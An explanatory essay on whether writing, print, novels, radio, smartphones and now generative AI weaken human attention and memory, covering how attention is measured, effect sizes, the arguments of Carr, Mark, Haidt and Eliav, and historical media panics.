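# How past technologies changed human attention and thinking, and what this suggests about generative AI

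## Attention, memory and how a technology's effects are measured

People worried that writing, radio, search engines and smartphones would weaken the mind, and they now have the same worry about generative AI, which produces text, images, code or other content on request. Psychologists have tested parts of this worry for decades. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 565 empirical papers on the harms of digital technology and 22 more on AI, found in a separate search. Of the 565, roughly 35% deal with attention and just under 20% with memory. Attention and memory each include several abilities, and a technology could plausibly affect one without affecting the others.

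### Attention and working memory

Attention is the selection of some information or activity for processing at the expense of the rest. It also varies in amount. *Attention and Effort* (Kahneman, 1973) illustrates this with two schoolboys who are ignoring their teacher. One is directing his attention to a detective story instead, while the other is half asleep and has less attention to give to anything.

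Selective attention lets a guest at a loud party follow one conversation out of several. The standard laboratory test is the Stroop test, in which people see colour words printed in ink of a different colour (such as "red" in blue ink) and have to name the ink colour. Literate adults can hardly help reading the word, and the resulting delay and errors measure how well a person ignores irrelevant material. Following one conversation at a party is usually easier. According to Kahneman, people can generally focus on one object among many without much trouble, but can barely stop themselves from taking in irrelevant features of the object they are looking at.

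Sustained attention means keeping attention on one task over minutes or longer, as a driver must on an empty motorway at night. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* recounts that its study began in earnest after wartime British radar operators grew less efficient as their shifts wore on. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer tick round a blank clock face for two hours and respond whenever it made a double-length jump. After half an hour, their performance had slipped. A common modern test, the Sustained Attention to Response Task, takes under five minutes. Digits from 1 to 9 flash up one at a time, 225 in all, and participants press a key for every digit except 3. *Measuring Situational Cognitive Performance in the Wild* explains that pressing soon becomes automatic, so people whose minds wander press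 for the 3 as well, and these wrong presses are the main score. It is less certain whether all such tests measure one underlying ability. Grahn and Manly (2012), in *Common Neural Recruitment across Diverse Sustained Attention Tasks*, point out that "sustained attention" may at one level just describe what a dull task demands.

Divided attention is the ability to do two things at once. Drivers talk to their passengers but usually stop when turning into traffic, because the turn needs the attention the conversation was using. Researchers measure divided attention with a dual task, in which participants work on a main task while also responding to a signal that appears at unpredictable moments. Slow or missed responses indicate how much attention the main task was using.

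Working memory is the small amount of information a person can hold and use at one moment. Kahneman illustrates it with a simple exercise. Remembering the digits seven, two, five, nine for ten seconds is easy. Multiplying 83 by 27 mentally is much harder, because a person has to remember the 1,660 from the first step while working out the 581 in the second. People also use working memory to remember a door code between reading it and typing it in. The usual test is digit span, in which an examiner reads out longer and longer strings of digits and the participant repeats them, sometimes backwards.

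### What people can attend to and what they do attend to

Someone who switches screens every minute at a desk may still concentrate for an hour in an examination. The switching reflects attention allocation, which is what a person actually attends to and for how long. The hour in the examination is evidence of attentional capacity, which is how well a person can attend when trying to, as measured by a test. Much of the dispute over technology depends on this distinction, because a complaint such as "nobody can concentrate any more" could be about either. A log of how often people change windows records allocation, while the Stroop test and the digit test aim to measure capacity. Years of rapid switching might eventually reduce capacity, but a record of the switching alone cannot show whether this happens.

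Kahneman's theory includes a similar division, although he uses "capacity" for the total effort available at a given moment, which rises and falls with how alert a person is. On his account, an activity can fail because there is too little capacity to meet its demands, or because what he calls the allocation policy directs the capacity elsewhere. That policy depends on several things, including the person's current intention and standing dispositions that work without any intention, such as the tendency to notice a sudden movement or the sound of one's own name. A device that flashes and chimes triggers these dispositions, and it can redirect attention without changing how much is available.

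The two are hard to separate in practice, since a test reveals capacity only if the participant tries. A 1968 experiment by Kahneman and two colleagues offers some reassurance. They paid or fined people ten cents on some trials and two cents on others, and used the width of the pupil as a sign of effort. The larger stake made a marginal difference on an easy task and none on a harder one. Kahneman inferred that once people engage with a task, its difficulty largely determines how hard they work. But he called the study far from conclusive, and people can always stop working altogether. *Is attention really effort?* (2018) criticizes his book for never clearly defining effort.

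How people allocate their attention matters even if their capacity for it never changes. In a 1971 essay on organisations, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *Economics of information overload* (2015), the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that information consumes attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", much as an abundance of rabbits makes lettuce scarce. By this reasoning, most of the cost of a newspaper is the value of the time its readers spend on it. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) describes another of Simon's examples, a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind during busy periods in world affairs. The ministry bought much faster printers, apparently without anyone considering whether its officials could read any faster.

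Simon's argument does not require minds to have become weaker, since the demands on attention can multiply while the supply stays the same. The political scientist Karl Deutsch, replying to Simon at the time, added that to attend to something, a person has to recognise that it deserves notice, keep track of it, work out what it resembles, respond, and learn from the result. Several of these steps involve memory, which is one reason arguments about attention and arguments about memory tend to overlap.

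A habit is behaviour that a cue triggers with little deliberate choice, such as checking a phone whenever a queue stops moving. Cognitive offloading means using an action or a tool to reduce the mental work of a task, as when someone writes a shopping list instead of memorising the items.

### What each kind of study can show

In a cross-sectional survey, researchers measure everyone once and look for things that go together. Suppose such a survey of a thousand students finds that the heaviest phone users have the poorest concentration. This could be because phones harm concentration. It could also be reverse causation, meaning that students who already find it hard to concentrate reach for their phones more often. Or it could be confounding, meaning that a third factor, such as poor sleep or a chaotic home, causes both the phone use and the poor concentration.

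Both problems arise in practice. Žnidarič and colleagues report that social and economic circumstances often influence both technology use and mental performance, and that in some studies of children, earlier attention problems predicted more screen time later. Surveys also tend to rely on people's own estimates of their use, which Wilmer, Sherman and Chein (2017), in *Smartphones and Cognition*, judged to be only modestly related to actual use, if at all. Following the same people for years helps show whether phone use or trouble concentrating came first, but a bad home life can precede both. Such studies are a minority. About three quarters of the papers in Žnidarič and colleagues' main group used measurements taken on a single occasion. So did all the AI papers, except for two that also had a component lasting some weeks.

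A natural experiment uses an event that changes some people's exposure to a technology for reasons unrelated to those people. A typical candidate is a phone ban that reaches some schools a year before others. The researcher compares the change in test scores at the early schools with the change over the same period at the rest. If scores rise by five points in the first group and two in the second, the estimated effect of the ban is three points. That estimate depends on the two groups having followed the same trend before the ban and on nothing else having changed when it began, but a head teacher who bans phones may well tighten discipline generally. Even a sound estimate covers only the effect of the ban, not the effect of having owned a phone since the age of ten.

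Randomised trials deal with confounding most directly. If a coin toss decides who gives up their phone, the two groups will be alike on average in sleep, income, temperament and every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. But smartphones are so widespread, Wilmer and colleagues note, that assigning people to live with or without one is nearly impossible, and the rare adults who have never used one differ from everybody else in age, income and other respects. True experiments have therefore mostly measured momentary effects. Putting the phone in another room for an hour can show what it does during that hour, but it reveals little about the effects of ten years of use. The choice of outcome matters too, especially for tools that do part of the work. A student's score with a calculator and the same student's later score without it measure different things, and the two can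 move in opposite directions.

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. This reduces the uncertainty that comes from small samples and can show whether results differ between groups, such as children and adults. It cannot correct a flaw that the studies share. For example, pooling a hundred cross-sectional surveys gives a precise correlation, but the supposed effect could still be the cause. Journals also publish striking results more readily than null ones, and Lakens (2013) warns in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* that pooled estimates may therefore be too high. The conclusions that any kind of review can support also depend on how the reviewers chose the studies. Žnidarič and colleagues deliberately looked for documented harms, and they acknowledge that their collection therefore cannot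 support a claim about the net effect of digital technology.

### How large is an effect?

Researchers score tests of attention and memory in different units, such as milliseconds, wrong key presses or digits recalled. To compare results across tests, they convert the difference between two groups into an effect size, usually *d*, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. *What Effect Size Is and Why It Is Important* (Coe, 2002) describes an experiment in which 38 children listened to a story and answered twenty questions about it, half at nine in the morning and half at three in the afternoon. The morning group averaged 15.2 and the afternoon group 17.9. With a standard deviation of 3.3, *d* is 2.7 divided by 3.3, or about 0.8.

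By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. *Translating the Statistical Representation of the Effects of Education Interventions* (Lipsey and colleagues, 2012) converts these values to percentages, assuming that scores in both groups follow a bell curve. If two groups do not differ, half of each scores above the other's average. At *d* = 0.2, about 58% of the higher group score above the lower group's average, rising to 69% at 0.5 and 79% at 0.8. *Meaningful Associations Redux* (Dick, Comer and colleagues, 2025) puts the difference in height between American men and women aged 19 at a *d* of about 1.03. A sample of only thirty men and thirty women from the same survey gave 0.86, so small studies can be off by a fair amount even when measuring something as simple as height.

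Lakens stresses that the conventional labels are arbitrary. A "small" effect can matter a great deal if it reaches millions of people or concerns something grave. It may also be respectable by the standards of its field. The Center for Global Development found a median effect on learning of 0.10 among randomised trials of education programmes in low- and middle-income countries, so an effect of 0.2 on schoolwork would be twice the median. The quality of the design also matters. Best Evidence Encyclopedia's *Interpreting effect sizes* ranks an effect of 0.20 from a large randomised experiment above one of 0.90 from a small study that matched similar participants. Statistical significance, by contrast, indicates how surprising a result would be if there were no real difference, and it depends heavily on the number of participants. Dick and colleagues point out that with a large enough sample,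 almost any difference becomes significant, however trivial.

Many experiments on phones and attention test the same people twice, once under each condition. Researchers then often report *dz*, a variant of *d* that needs particular care. It divides the average change by the spread of the *changes*, whereas *d* divides by the spread of people's scores. Lakens illustrates the difference with invented ratings of two films, which average 8.7 and 7.7 out of ten. If two separate groups of ten people gave the ratings, *d* is 1.13, but if the same ten people rated both films, *dz* is 1.50. The average difference is one point in both cases. But people who liked one film tended to like the other, so the individual differences vary less than the ratings, and dividing by a smaller spread gives a bigger number.

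When scores are equally spread on both occasions, *dz* = *d* / √(2(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the correlation between a person's two scores. At *r* = 0.5, the two measures are equal. At *r* = 0.9, which a reliable test can reach, a *d* of 0.2 corresponds to a *dz* of about 0.45. A reader who applied the usual labels would then mistake a small effect for a medium one. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* (Caldwell and Vigotsky, 2020) describes *dz* as a signal-to-noise ratio, which reflects how consistently people changed as well as how much. With a *d* of 0.2, 58% of one group scores above the other group's average, while a *dz* of 0.2 means that about 58% of people moved in the direction of the effect, possibly by very little.

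## The case that new media have weakened attention

Much of the present debate goes back to *Is Google Making Us Stupid?*, an essay in the *Atlantic* by the American writer Nicholas Carr (2008). Carr reported that he used to read long stretches of prose for hours, but his concentration now often drifted after two or three pages. He blamed more than a decade of searching and surfing online. His complaint was about attentional capacity as well as attention allocation, because he struggled with books even when he was trying to read them. Friends and bloggers had noticed something similar in themselves. One of them, the pathologist Bruce Friedman, told Carr that he could no longer read *War and Peace* and skimmed any blog post longer than three or four paragraphs.

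Carr admitted that anecdotes prove little. His more systematic evidence came from researchers at University College London, who had examined logs from two research websites. Visitors typically read one or two pages of an article or book before jumping to another source, and the researchers found no evidence that people went back to the long articles they saved. The logs record how people divided their attention on those sites, but not whether anyone had become worse at reading. Scholars may have skimmed printed journals just as quickly.

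### How Carr, Wolf, Mark and Haidt differ

Carr's book *The Shallows* (2010) focuses more on the brain, arguing that a medium acts on the nervous system whatever its content. According to Open Culture's *Cognitive Consequences* (2010), Carr cites research in which readers of hypertext (text with clickable links) had more trouble understanding and remembering it. He also makes an evolutionary argument, quoted by Big Think, that early humans benefited from shifting their attention quickly to learn about their surroundings, and that people learned to concentrate only later, especially through printed books. If so, reading for long stretches goes against an older tendency, and people could lose the skill fairly easily.

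Maryanne Wolf, a developmental psychologist whom Carr interviewed for the essay, fears that online reading, which favours efficiency and immediacy, leaves people decoding text without making the rich mental connections that she calls deep reading. Reading doesn't come naturally as speech does, so every reader has to build the brain circuits for it, and the kind of reading a person practises shapes those circuits. Someone could lose the ability to read deeply without doing any worse on the Stroop test.

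Gloria Mark, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, has spent two decades recording how often office workers switch tasks at their computers. The average time on one screen task fell from about two and a half minutes to about 47 seconds, which is the main result of her book *Attention Span* (2023), according to Scientific American's *How to recover your shrinking attention span*. Mark regards this mainly as a change of habit. In a note of 4 December, she wrote that people can still pay attention but do not practise deep attention in today's digital environment (Mark, 2026).

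Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, focuses mainly on children. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), he lists fragmented attention as one of four basic harms of a childhood spent on smartphones, alongside lost sleep, less time with other people and addiction. A child constantly interrupted by a phone may never fully acquire the reading skills that an adult who reads less already has but may be neglecting.

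These claims lead to different predictions. If Mark is right, an adult who puts the phone away and wants to read should recover fairly quickly, and laboratory tests should show little decline. Carr's account implies that the same adult would struggle even in a quiet room. Wolf's account implies that people will understand long texts less well, and Haidt's implies that the damage will be greatest among people who had smartphones during adolescence. Evidence for one claim may therefore provide little support for the others.

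### The argument in four premises

Together with more recent warnings about AI, these accounts suggest a general argument with four premises:

1. Use strengthens attention, and disuse weakens it.
2. Recent media reward rapid switching.
3. The switching habit carries over to life away from the screen.
4. Generative AI removes many of the remaining occasions for mental effort.

To show that attention depends on use, researchers would need to change how much people practise and then test them on something unfamiliar. For example, they could assign half of a group to read long texts every day for six months and test everyone's sustained attention before and after. Evidence from brain scans is less direct. Nilli Lavie, a neuroscientist at University College London, has found that people with more grey matter in parts of the frontal cortex are better at resisting distraction. She suggests that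 this tissue might shrink if people do not exercise their attention, but Scientific American reports that she has no data showing this.

To support the claim that media reward people for switching attention, researchers need logs of what people do and experiments that vary one feature of a device, such as its notifications. This claim is probably the easiest of the four to support. Carr adds that companies have a commercial motive to encourage switching, because they collect more data and can show more advertisements when people click more links, and they earn less from leisurely reading.

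It is harder to show that effects on attention carry over to times when people aren't using their devices. That requires testing people away from the device, for example by randomly assigning some of them to use their phones less for a month and then asking everyone to read a printed chapter. Mark has found that workers interrupt themselves about as often as other people or devices interrupt them, and that when outside interruptions decrease, self-interruptions often increase. This suggests that a habit can persist without its original cue. But her workers were still at their computers, with distractions within easy reach, so the finding doesn't show whether the habit persists away from the device.

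Carr describes how the habit could also spread without any change in people's abilities, as older media adapt to what they think audiences now expect. In March 2008 the *New York Times* devoted its second and third pages to article summaries, and television programmes were adding lines of moving text. Some students now study extracts instead of the whole novels they might once have read. When the novelist Elif Shafak asked why TED talks were getting shorter, she was told that the world's attention span had shrunk. If schools and broadcasters act on that belief, they give people fewer chances to practise concentrating, even if the belief is false.

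Studies of generative AI need to measure which tasks people hand over, whether they spend the saved effort on other demanding work, and how their performance without AI changes. Someone who lets a chatbot draft routine emails and spends the extra hour reading a difficult book, for example, has not lost any practice overall.

### From interruption to habit

Suppose someone is reading a long report at work when an email notification appears, much like an example Carr uses. The movement and sound trigger the involuntary dispositions that Kahneman described, and the reader looks. Usually the message is dull, but occasionally it is good news or a joke from a friend. Psychologists call rewarding someone after an unpredictable number of attempts variable-ratio reinforcement, and slot machines work this way. *The Cognitive Divergence* (Eliav, 2026) states that behaviour people learn under this schedule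 is the slowest to die out once the rewards stop. In a passage of *The Shallows* that Heroic quotes, Carr compares internet users to laboratory rats pressing levers for pellets.

After enough repetitions, checking for messages becomes a habit, and a difficult sentence or a moment of boredom is enough to prompt it even when no message has arrived. In SXSW London's interview *The Author Who Published Groundbreaking Research on Short Attention Spans* (2026), Mark says that TikTok can hook a new user in roughly 35 minutes. Her only evidence there is her own first session, so the figure is best read as an illustration.

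Each check also makes the report harder to resume, because part of the argument has dropped out of the reader's working memory. Someone interrupted while multiplying 83 by 27 may likewise forget that 83 times 20 is 1,660 and have to work it out again. Mark's research indicates that people who switch rapidly make more errors, take longer over each task and experience more stress.

The last step in the argument is that new media displace reading. Time spent on feeds is not available for books, and if interruptions make books slower and more tiring to read, people have less reason to pick one up. Mark argues that reading books exercises working memory, reflection and deliberation in a way that short videos do not. Any decline would be in reading long texts rather than in reading overall, since Carr thought people in 2008 might well be reading more than they had in the 1970s. This step is also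 the most speculative. There is good evidence for the immediate harms of switching attention, but someone who loses an hour to interruptions may still be able to read perfectly well the next day.

### Extending the argument to generative AI

A chatbot need not flash or chime as a social media feed does, and one answer may replace a search through ten browser tabs, so it could even reduce switching. Those who extend the argument to AI therefore emphasise lost effort more than distraction. In a 2025 essay on AI in education, excerpted in Nielsen's *The Myth of Automated Learning* (2025), Carr argues that the threat to learning itself matters more than cheating. A student's paper is only a proxy for the work of reading sources, weighing evidence and forming an argument, and it can be thrown away once graded. If a chatbot writes the paper, the student has not done that work.

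On 20 November, introducing a post about AI and the "illusion of competence", Mark (2026) wrote that one of the greatest risks is that people gradually stop recognising how well they are thinking. She worries that their work may improve while their thinking does not. In August she had told NBC Palm Springs' *Your Health Today* (2026) that people increasingly offload memory to their devices, and that spending less time on any one thing makes it harder to learn. But she does not regard all AI as harmful. Tyson's *Can Conversational AI Revive Our Declining Attention Spans?* introduces a podcast, on which she appeared, about how well-designed AI might repair some of the damage.

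Westerbeek (2026), in *How AI is rewiring the human brain*, makes the broadest version of the case by comparing five generations, from Baby Boomers, who grew up when finding information took effort, to Generation Alpha, for whom instant answers are normal. In a summary of the paper, Westerbeek argues that searching, doubting and revising train attention and memory, and recommends that students think first and consult AI afterwards. The paper is a philosophical argument and offers no new measurements. Generations also differ in schooling and much else, so comparing them could not isolate the effect of AI even with measurements.

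Nautilus reports that the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij has warned of a "downward spiral" in which people who rely on chatbots lose expertise and may then be less able to spot the chatbots' mistakes.

### The delegation feedback loop

Eliav turns this kind of spiral into an explicit hypothesis, the delegation feedback loop. The paper begins with an office worker who asks an AI assistant for a two-sentence reply declining a meeting, a job of perhaps thirty seconds. The central concept is the delegation threshold, which is best understood as how demanding a task must be before someone hands it to AI. (Eliav formally defines it as the level *below* which people delegate, but the argument works only if a lower threshold means more delegation.)

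Eliav hypothesizes that as AI becomes more capable, faster and cheaper, people start handing over easier tasks. They get less practice at writing, concentrating and holding material in mind, and those abilities decline. More tasks then seem hard, so people delegate even more, and their abilities decline further. Eliav excludes tasks that a person could not have done anyway, such as processing a document of 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models handle text), because delegating them takes away no practice. Eliav also does not attribute changes in attention to AI if they happened before it became widespread.

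The evidence for a falling threshold consists mostly of usage surveys. In March 2024, 15% of American internet users had used AI to write emails, and a survey of 31,000 people that year found that over 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI. These figures show that people delegate some easy work, but a single survey cannot show a trend. Eliav also cites records from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of AI models. The average prompt on OpenRouter grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000 over the year to November 2025, mainly because of programming. This suggests people were delegating larger tasks, although short requests remained the most common.

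Eliav supports the claim about lost practice partly with a study of 666 people in which heavier AI users showed weaker critical thinking. The direction of causation is unclear, since people who dislike effortful thinking may use AI more. On the decline in ability, Eliav acknowledges that no study has measured the same people's attention or writing over several years of AI use. Eliav calls this absence "more troubling than reassuring", but missing evidence does not support the hypothesis. The final step, from weaker abilities to still more delegation, has no separate evidence, and some people might respond to a loss of skill by practising more.

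The paper's most striking numbers are also less solid than they look. Eliav estimates that the amount of text a person can effectively take in fell from about 16,000 tokens in 2004 to 1,800 in 2026. The formula is

*effective context span* = *S* × *R* × *C*

where *S* is the number of seconds spent reading one document, *R* is reading speed in tokens per second, and *C* is a factor for how much rereading helps comprehension. For 2004 this gives 1,515 × 5.28 × 2.0, and for 2026 it gives 284 × 5.28 × 1.2. Reading speed comes from a meta-analysis of 190 studies, but it is the same in both years. The entire ninefold drop therefore comes from *S* and *C*, and Eliav says plainly that both are modelling estimates. Holding *C* constant still produces a fall to 3,000 tokens, because *S* falls by assumption.

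The estimate of *S* draws on Mark's measurements, which end in 2020 after several years of little change. Eliav nevertheless cuts *S* by more than half between 2020 and 2026, partly on the assumption that AI makes people return to documents less often, and admits that this is partly circular. The result estimates how long people typically spend with a document, so it describes how they allocate attention rather than their capacity for it.

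### Does a changed brain mean a weaker one?

Carr's argument about the brain rests on plasticity, the brain's ability to form and break connections throughout life. In a passage that TriQuarterly quotes, he writes that the internet is "literally changing the structure of our brain". The main weakness is that all learning changes the brain, including learning the piano or a second language. Carr's own essay contains a good counterexample in readers of Chinese, who develop different reading circuits from readers of an alphabet. Nobody concludes that either group has been harmed.

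Evidence of harm would have to show that people do worse at something that matters, even when they try. Brain activity alone is ambiguous. Eliav cites an experiment in which 20 people showed less activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex during mental tasks after 20 minutes of social media, and interprets this as impairment. Less activity could also mean that they were not trying as hard, or that the tasks required less effort.

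Carr could reply that he is concerned with the kind of change, since someone who practises skimming is not practising concentration. That is reasonable, but plasticity also means that a brain that has adapted to skimming could adapt back. Nelson Cowan, a psychologist at the University of Missouri, told Scientific American that habits have changed more than biology, and that the question is how reversible those habits are. Mark is optimistic that they can be reversed, and compares reading to training a muscle. But muscles weaken without exercise, so the comparison fits poorly with her view that the ability remains intact. Reversibility is less of a problem for Haidt's version, since an ability that never developed in childhood may be harder to build later than one an adult has neglected. However, it too needs evidence that young people perform worse when they are trying to concentrate.

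## The case that each new medium provokes the same alarm

People once made complaints much like Carr's about writing, printed books, novels and radio, which most people now consider harmless or even good for the mind. Sceptics conclude that alarm is the usual response to a new medium and is weak evidence about its effects. Some go further and infer that the alarm about phones and AI is probably mistaken too, but the history supports that inference much less well.

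### Writing and printed books

The most famous early warning about a new medium is in Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth promises Thamus, the king of Egypt, that writing will make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories. Thamus replies that people who can rely on written marks will stop practising their memory, so Theuth has invented "an elixir not of memory, but of reminding" (in the Perseus Digital Library's translation). He adds that they will read many things without a teacher and seem to know a great deal while remaining mostly ignorant. His prediction about memory rests on one of Carr's premises, that disuse weakens an ability, and his prediction about false wisdom resembles Mark's worry about AI and the illusion of competence.

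Socrates is less hostile to writing than this story suggests. He sides with Thamus, but he allows that writing can remind people of what they already know, and he imagines an author storing up reminders for a forgetful old age. He also objects that a text cannot answer questions and that it gives the same words to every reader, including those who misunderstand them. Phaedrus teases Socrates for making up Egyptian stories, and neither Socrates nor Thamus mentions anyone whose memory has got worse.

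By the sixteenth century, scholars were complaining that there were too many books. *Reading Strategies for Coping With Information Overload ca. 1550-1700* (Blair, 2003) quotes the Swiss scholar Conrad Gesner, who in 1545 deplored a "confusing and harmful abundance of books" in the preface to his attempt to catalogue them all. In 1685 the French scholar Adrien Baillet feared that the growing number of books would return Europe to the barbarism that followed the fall of Rome, unless someone separated the useful ones from the rest. Baillet was introducing a nine-volume work that set out to do this, so he had some reason to exaggerate the danger. But the number of books had indeed grown. A typical French royal magistrate owned about sixty in the late fifteenth century, whereas Montesquieu, also a magistrate, owned more than three thousand in the early eighteenth.

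Complaints about having too many books are older than the printing press. In 1255 Vincent of Beauvais justified a four-volume digest by saying that there were too many books to read and remember in the time available. Printing also did not cause the same alarm everywhere. Alexander, in notes on Blair's book *Too Much to Know*, quotes her remark that printing existed in China for centuries without people considering it a cause of abundance. If so, a new medium does not automatically cause alarm, and the circumstances of European scholars must help explain theirs.

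Scholars in the seventeenth century also argued about indexes, dictionaries and digests, which some blamed for a decline in learning since about 1600. Gabriel Naudé, a librarian who liked such books, described a respected scholar who looked up a difficult word in one of his fifty dictionaries and copied out more than a page. The scholar then told a friend that readers would think the passage had taken him more than two days. This dispute is closer than Gesner's complaint to present worries about students who submit a chatbot's essay, because dictionaries and chatbots both let people display learning without doing the work.

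### Novels

In the eighteenth century, many people worried that the young were reading too much. History Today's *The Media's First Moral Panic* lists diagnoses including reading addiction, reading fever and reading mania. Vicesimus Knox, an English clergyman and headmaster, explicitly linked the worry to attention in a 1779 essay. In the version printed in *The works of Vicesimus Knox*, he argues that novels "fix attention so deeply", and give such lively pleasure, that a mind used to them cannot bear serious study. He thought a boy who could get hold of Henry Fielding's *Tom Jones* would not study his Latin grammar, and would no longer enjoy Livy or Homer. Knox still recommended *Robinson Crusoe* for the young, and thought a hard-working adult could safely relax with Fielding.

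Kelly (1985), in *'This Pestiferous Reading'*, quotes many similar attacks. A 1792 tract claimed that novel readers were seldom capable of attending to books of solid instruction. In 1821 a Liverpool magazine described a young businessman whose addiction to novels had supposedly bankrupted him, and two weeks later another contributor compared heavy novel reading to heavy drinking. Kelly argues that this hostility had much to do with class. Critics associated novels with aristocratic vice and feared that tradesmen's daughters and servants would imitate it. Many worried more about sexual morals and idleness than about concentration. Disapproval began to ease only after Walter Scott's novels had sold in huge numbers and won over the critics, although nobody had shown by then that novel readers could study.

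Knox's complaint also differs from Carr's. Both men blamed a new medium when people could not settle to demanding books, but Knox thought novels held attention too firmly. Carr's acquaintance who could no longer read *War and Peace* regretted losing that kind of absorption.

### Radio

Psychologist Amy Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) reports that Americans owned 6,000 radio sets in 1922, 1.5 million in 1923, 17 million by 1932 and 44 million by 1940. It also reports that by 1936 about nine in ten New York households had a set, and that the children in them listened for one to three hours a day.

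Some of the worries were about attention. A November 1929 newspaper clipping reproduced by Pessimists Archive warns that an adult who leaves the radio on all day is hindering a child "in developing concentration". A 1935 headline in the same collection reads *Movies and Radio Blamed for Poor Grades in School*. Other critics worried more about nerves and morals. Time magazine reported that a group of mothers in Scarsdale, New York, complained that children's programmes shattered nerves and taught bad grammar, while their children voted for thrillers.

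In 1935 Sidonie Gruenberg, director of the Child Study Association of America, wrote that radio was worse than earlier media because "no locks will keep this intruder out". She wrote this even though she recognised that the cinema, the car, the telephone, sensational newspapers and magazines, comic strips and cheap paperbacks had all caused parents similar worry fairly recently.

The American paediatrician Mary Preston published the most alarming study in 1941. She examined hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and judged more than half of them severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas, which many consumed "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Children who consumed more were more nervous and fearful, slept and ate worse, and had poorer general health. But the dramas may not have caused these problems. Anxious children may have sought out thrillers, or neglectful parents may have left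 their children both unhappy and free to listen all evening. Preston also judged addiction by her own standard, which may have been too broad, since most of the children met it.

Other researchers were less alarmed. De Boer recorded children's heartbeats, breathing and blood pressure as they listened, and found that the crack of a bat at a crucial moment in a baseball game affected them far more than an eerie scream. The account comes from *Radio Showmanship*, a trade magazine with an interest in reassuring parents, and the experiment measured brief excitement, not lasting change. *Therapeutic horror* (Krutnik, 2023) reports that some experts thought thrillers gave children a healthy emotional release. Dennis, in *Chills and thrills*, found that many of the questions people asked about radio violence in the 1930s and 1940s resembled later ones about television.

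### Orben's Sisyphean cycle

Orben named her theory after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder uphill forever. In her account, psychologists likewise start again from the bottom with each new technology, in a cycle of four stages.

The first is panic creation. Many people believe that technology drives social change and that society can do little to steer it. Orben cites a study in which 53% of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that cannot be stopped. When children take up a new medium while adults are already worried about another trend, such as youth violence or depression, people readily connect the two. Orben also draws on the idea of a moral panic, a rapid rise in concern about a person, group or thing seen as a threat to society's values. The supposed victims are usually children or others with little power, and critics rarely think they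 are at risk themselves. Carr is an exception, since he began with his own trouble concentrating.

Politicians then take up the issue and pass the search for answers to scientists, which Orben calls political outsourcing. Politicians can win favourable headlines by defending children against an industry, and may prefer this to confronting inequality or poor schools. In 1954, for example, the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham argued that comic books contributed to delinquency. His work helped bring about restrictions on comics, but adolescent aggression remained a serious problem. Scientists benefit as well, because research on the latest worry attracts money and prestige.

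The third stage is wheel reinvention. Because researchers lack a shared theory of how media affect people, they begin by asking whether the new technology as a whole harms children in general. They gradually find that the answer depends on the child, the content and the reasons for use. By 1933, researchers studying films were asking whether the effects varied with age, gender and past experience, but researchers studying later media returned to the broad question. In 1951, one researcher complained that "we seem to go through the same stages". Early work on AI may be repeating the pattern, since hardly any of the AI papers that Žnidarič and colleagues found followed people over time.

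In the last stage, evidence arrives too slowly to guide policy, and by then the technology is so much a part of daily life that changing it is difficult and expensive. When a newer technology appears, the public, politicians and researchers turn to it, and the old worry usually fades before anyone has settled it.

Orben criticizes the way research restarts with each new medium, but her article does not prove that any of these media were harmless. She wants researchers to work faster so that society can spot harmful technologies and curtail them. She writes that such technologies may not exist yet, but that it is only a matter of time until they do. She recommends that researchers study a particular use of a technology in a particular population, state the period over which they expect an effect, and report the size of that effect.

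Her article predates today's chatbots, but others have since applied the idea of panic to AI. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* points out that portable cameras and drones went through "privacy panic cycles" before people accepted them, and suggests that at least some current concerns about AI may fade similarly. *From moral panic to pragmatic governance* (2026) proposes practical measures on AI in employment, education and ethics as an alternative to panic. Both papers make arguments about morals and policy, and neither settles how AI affects attention.

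### Fear of the unfamiliar

Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, tested one explanation for the recurring alarms. In December 2019 they gave 1,500 American adults a list of 24 technologies and social changes. Participants marked the ones they thought were contributing to a decline in today's youth and, separately, those they had experienced while growing up. Almost 73% blamed social media, compared with 31% for television, 5.3% for radio and 2.1% for novels.

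People were, on average, about nine percentage points more likely to blame things they had not grown up with. The gap shrank to about four points when the analysis allowed for some items being more widely feared than others, so unfamiliarity seems to explain only a modest part of the differences. Protzko and Schooler also told participants that children today appear to be in decline, which probably encouraged them to find something to blame. They make no claim about whether any of the items is harmful. People could exaggerate the danger of a new medium because it is unfamiliar, or overlook the danger of an old one because they are used to it.

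### From past alarms to the present one

An opinion piece republished by the Genetic Literacy Project makes the bolder sceptical claim that "the tech apocalypse never arrives." Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) opens similarly, with a list of predicted catastrophes from nuclear war to AI. Such a list proves little about predictions that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to write it if one had come true. Weaker attention is a different kind of harm, because a society could experience it and still produce such lists, perhaps without noticing that its attention had weakened.

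Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how far the history can take the sceptic:

*odds of harm given the alarm* = *odds of harm beforehand* × *P*(alarm | harm) / *P*(alarm | no harm)

The two probabilities are the chance of alarm if the medium is harmful and the chance of alarm if it is not. If people become alarmed about every new medium, both equal 1 and the alarm does not change the odds of harm. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that chatbots weaken attention should still think so after learning that many people are worried. The history is then a reason to disregard the alarm, but it is not evidence that AI is safe. To conclude that harm is unlikely, the sceptic also has to show that earlier media were harmless.

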